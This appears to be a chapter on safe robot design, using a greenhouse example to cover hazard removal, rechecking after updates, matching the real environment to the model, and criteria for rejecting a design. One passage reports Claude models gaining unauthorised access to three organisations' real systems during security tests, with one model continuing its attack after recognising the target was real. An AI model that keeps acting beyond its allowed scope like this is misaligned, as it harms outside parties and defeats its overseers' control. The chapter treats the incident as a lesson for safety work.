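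The designer can repeat the checks after every update, and can also favor changes that remove the hazard over changes that remove only one route to it. Covering the lamps keeps them dry whether the water comes from a hose or a flying pail, so it prevents this fire, while removing the hose does not. This reverses the earlier ranking, in which removing the hose gave the lower upper bound. The designer should make both changes if possible.

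A designer can also recalculate the upper bound with actions that the robot doesn't have yet, such as opening any latch or lifting any object. A hose behind a simple latch fails this test, but one in another building probably passes.

These precautions help, but they can fail in several ways. Rechecking requires someone to know what the update changed, and they can't tell from a manufacturer's note about "improved handling" whether the robot can now throw water. A robot that keeps learning at work may gain a skill without any update. The hazard may also be something the user needs, such as the heat lamps over the plants. The designer can cover the lamps but can't remove them, and a later update might teach the robot to take the covers off for cleaning. Removing one hazard also leaves the others in place. For example, covering the lamps doesn't protect an electrical socket beside the plants.

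### The greenhouse as built

All the calculations are about the greenhouse in the model. Someone still has to check that the real greenhouse matches the model, and this is easy to get wrong even with experts on both sides.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Although the earliest incidents dated from April, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew until a review in July that the environment differed from the one they thought they had built.

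Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The misconfiguration was only part of the problem, because one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added to its tests a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

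Both lessons apply to the greenhouse. The designer should pull on the cupboard door, because a work order for a lock doesn't prove that the cupboard is locked. The designer should also put the hose back, with the lamps cold, and watch what the robot does to see how much depends on the lock.

A greenhouse that matches the model today may not match it next month. Sikes's thesis considers only static environments and leaves to future research those that change or where several people or robots work at once. If there is a 2% chance each week that someone leaves the hose out, the chance that it happens at least once in a year is 65%. Someone who inspects the greenhouse monthly would find the hose about two weeks after it was left out, on average. By then, a robot that waters daily will have had about 15 chances to use the hose, and a cost-minimising robot will have used it at the first opportunity.

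Inspections therefore need to be about as frequent as the task itself, unless the design still works when people are careless. A tap that opens only with a key is one such design, because the gardener can leave the hose anywhere and the robot can't get water from it without the key. But someone still has to remember to take the key out of the tap.

### When to reject a design

A designer should reject a design, or send it back for more work, if any of the following is true:

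- The robot has no plan for one of its tasks, or the best plan exceeds the slack.
- The planner ran out of time on any check.
- The change causes damage while the robot is switched off, or stops someone from doing work that matters to them.
- One wrong fact in the user model pushes the divergence over the limit, and the actual user objects to the state the robot would reach.
- A trial run leaves behind anything the user objects to, whether or not there is a fluent for it.
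- The possible damage is serious, and the design only makes it less convenient for the robot to cause it.
- The robot's abilities have changed since the last check.
- Nobody has compared the real environment with the model, or nobody is responsible for doing it again.
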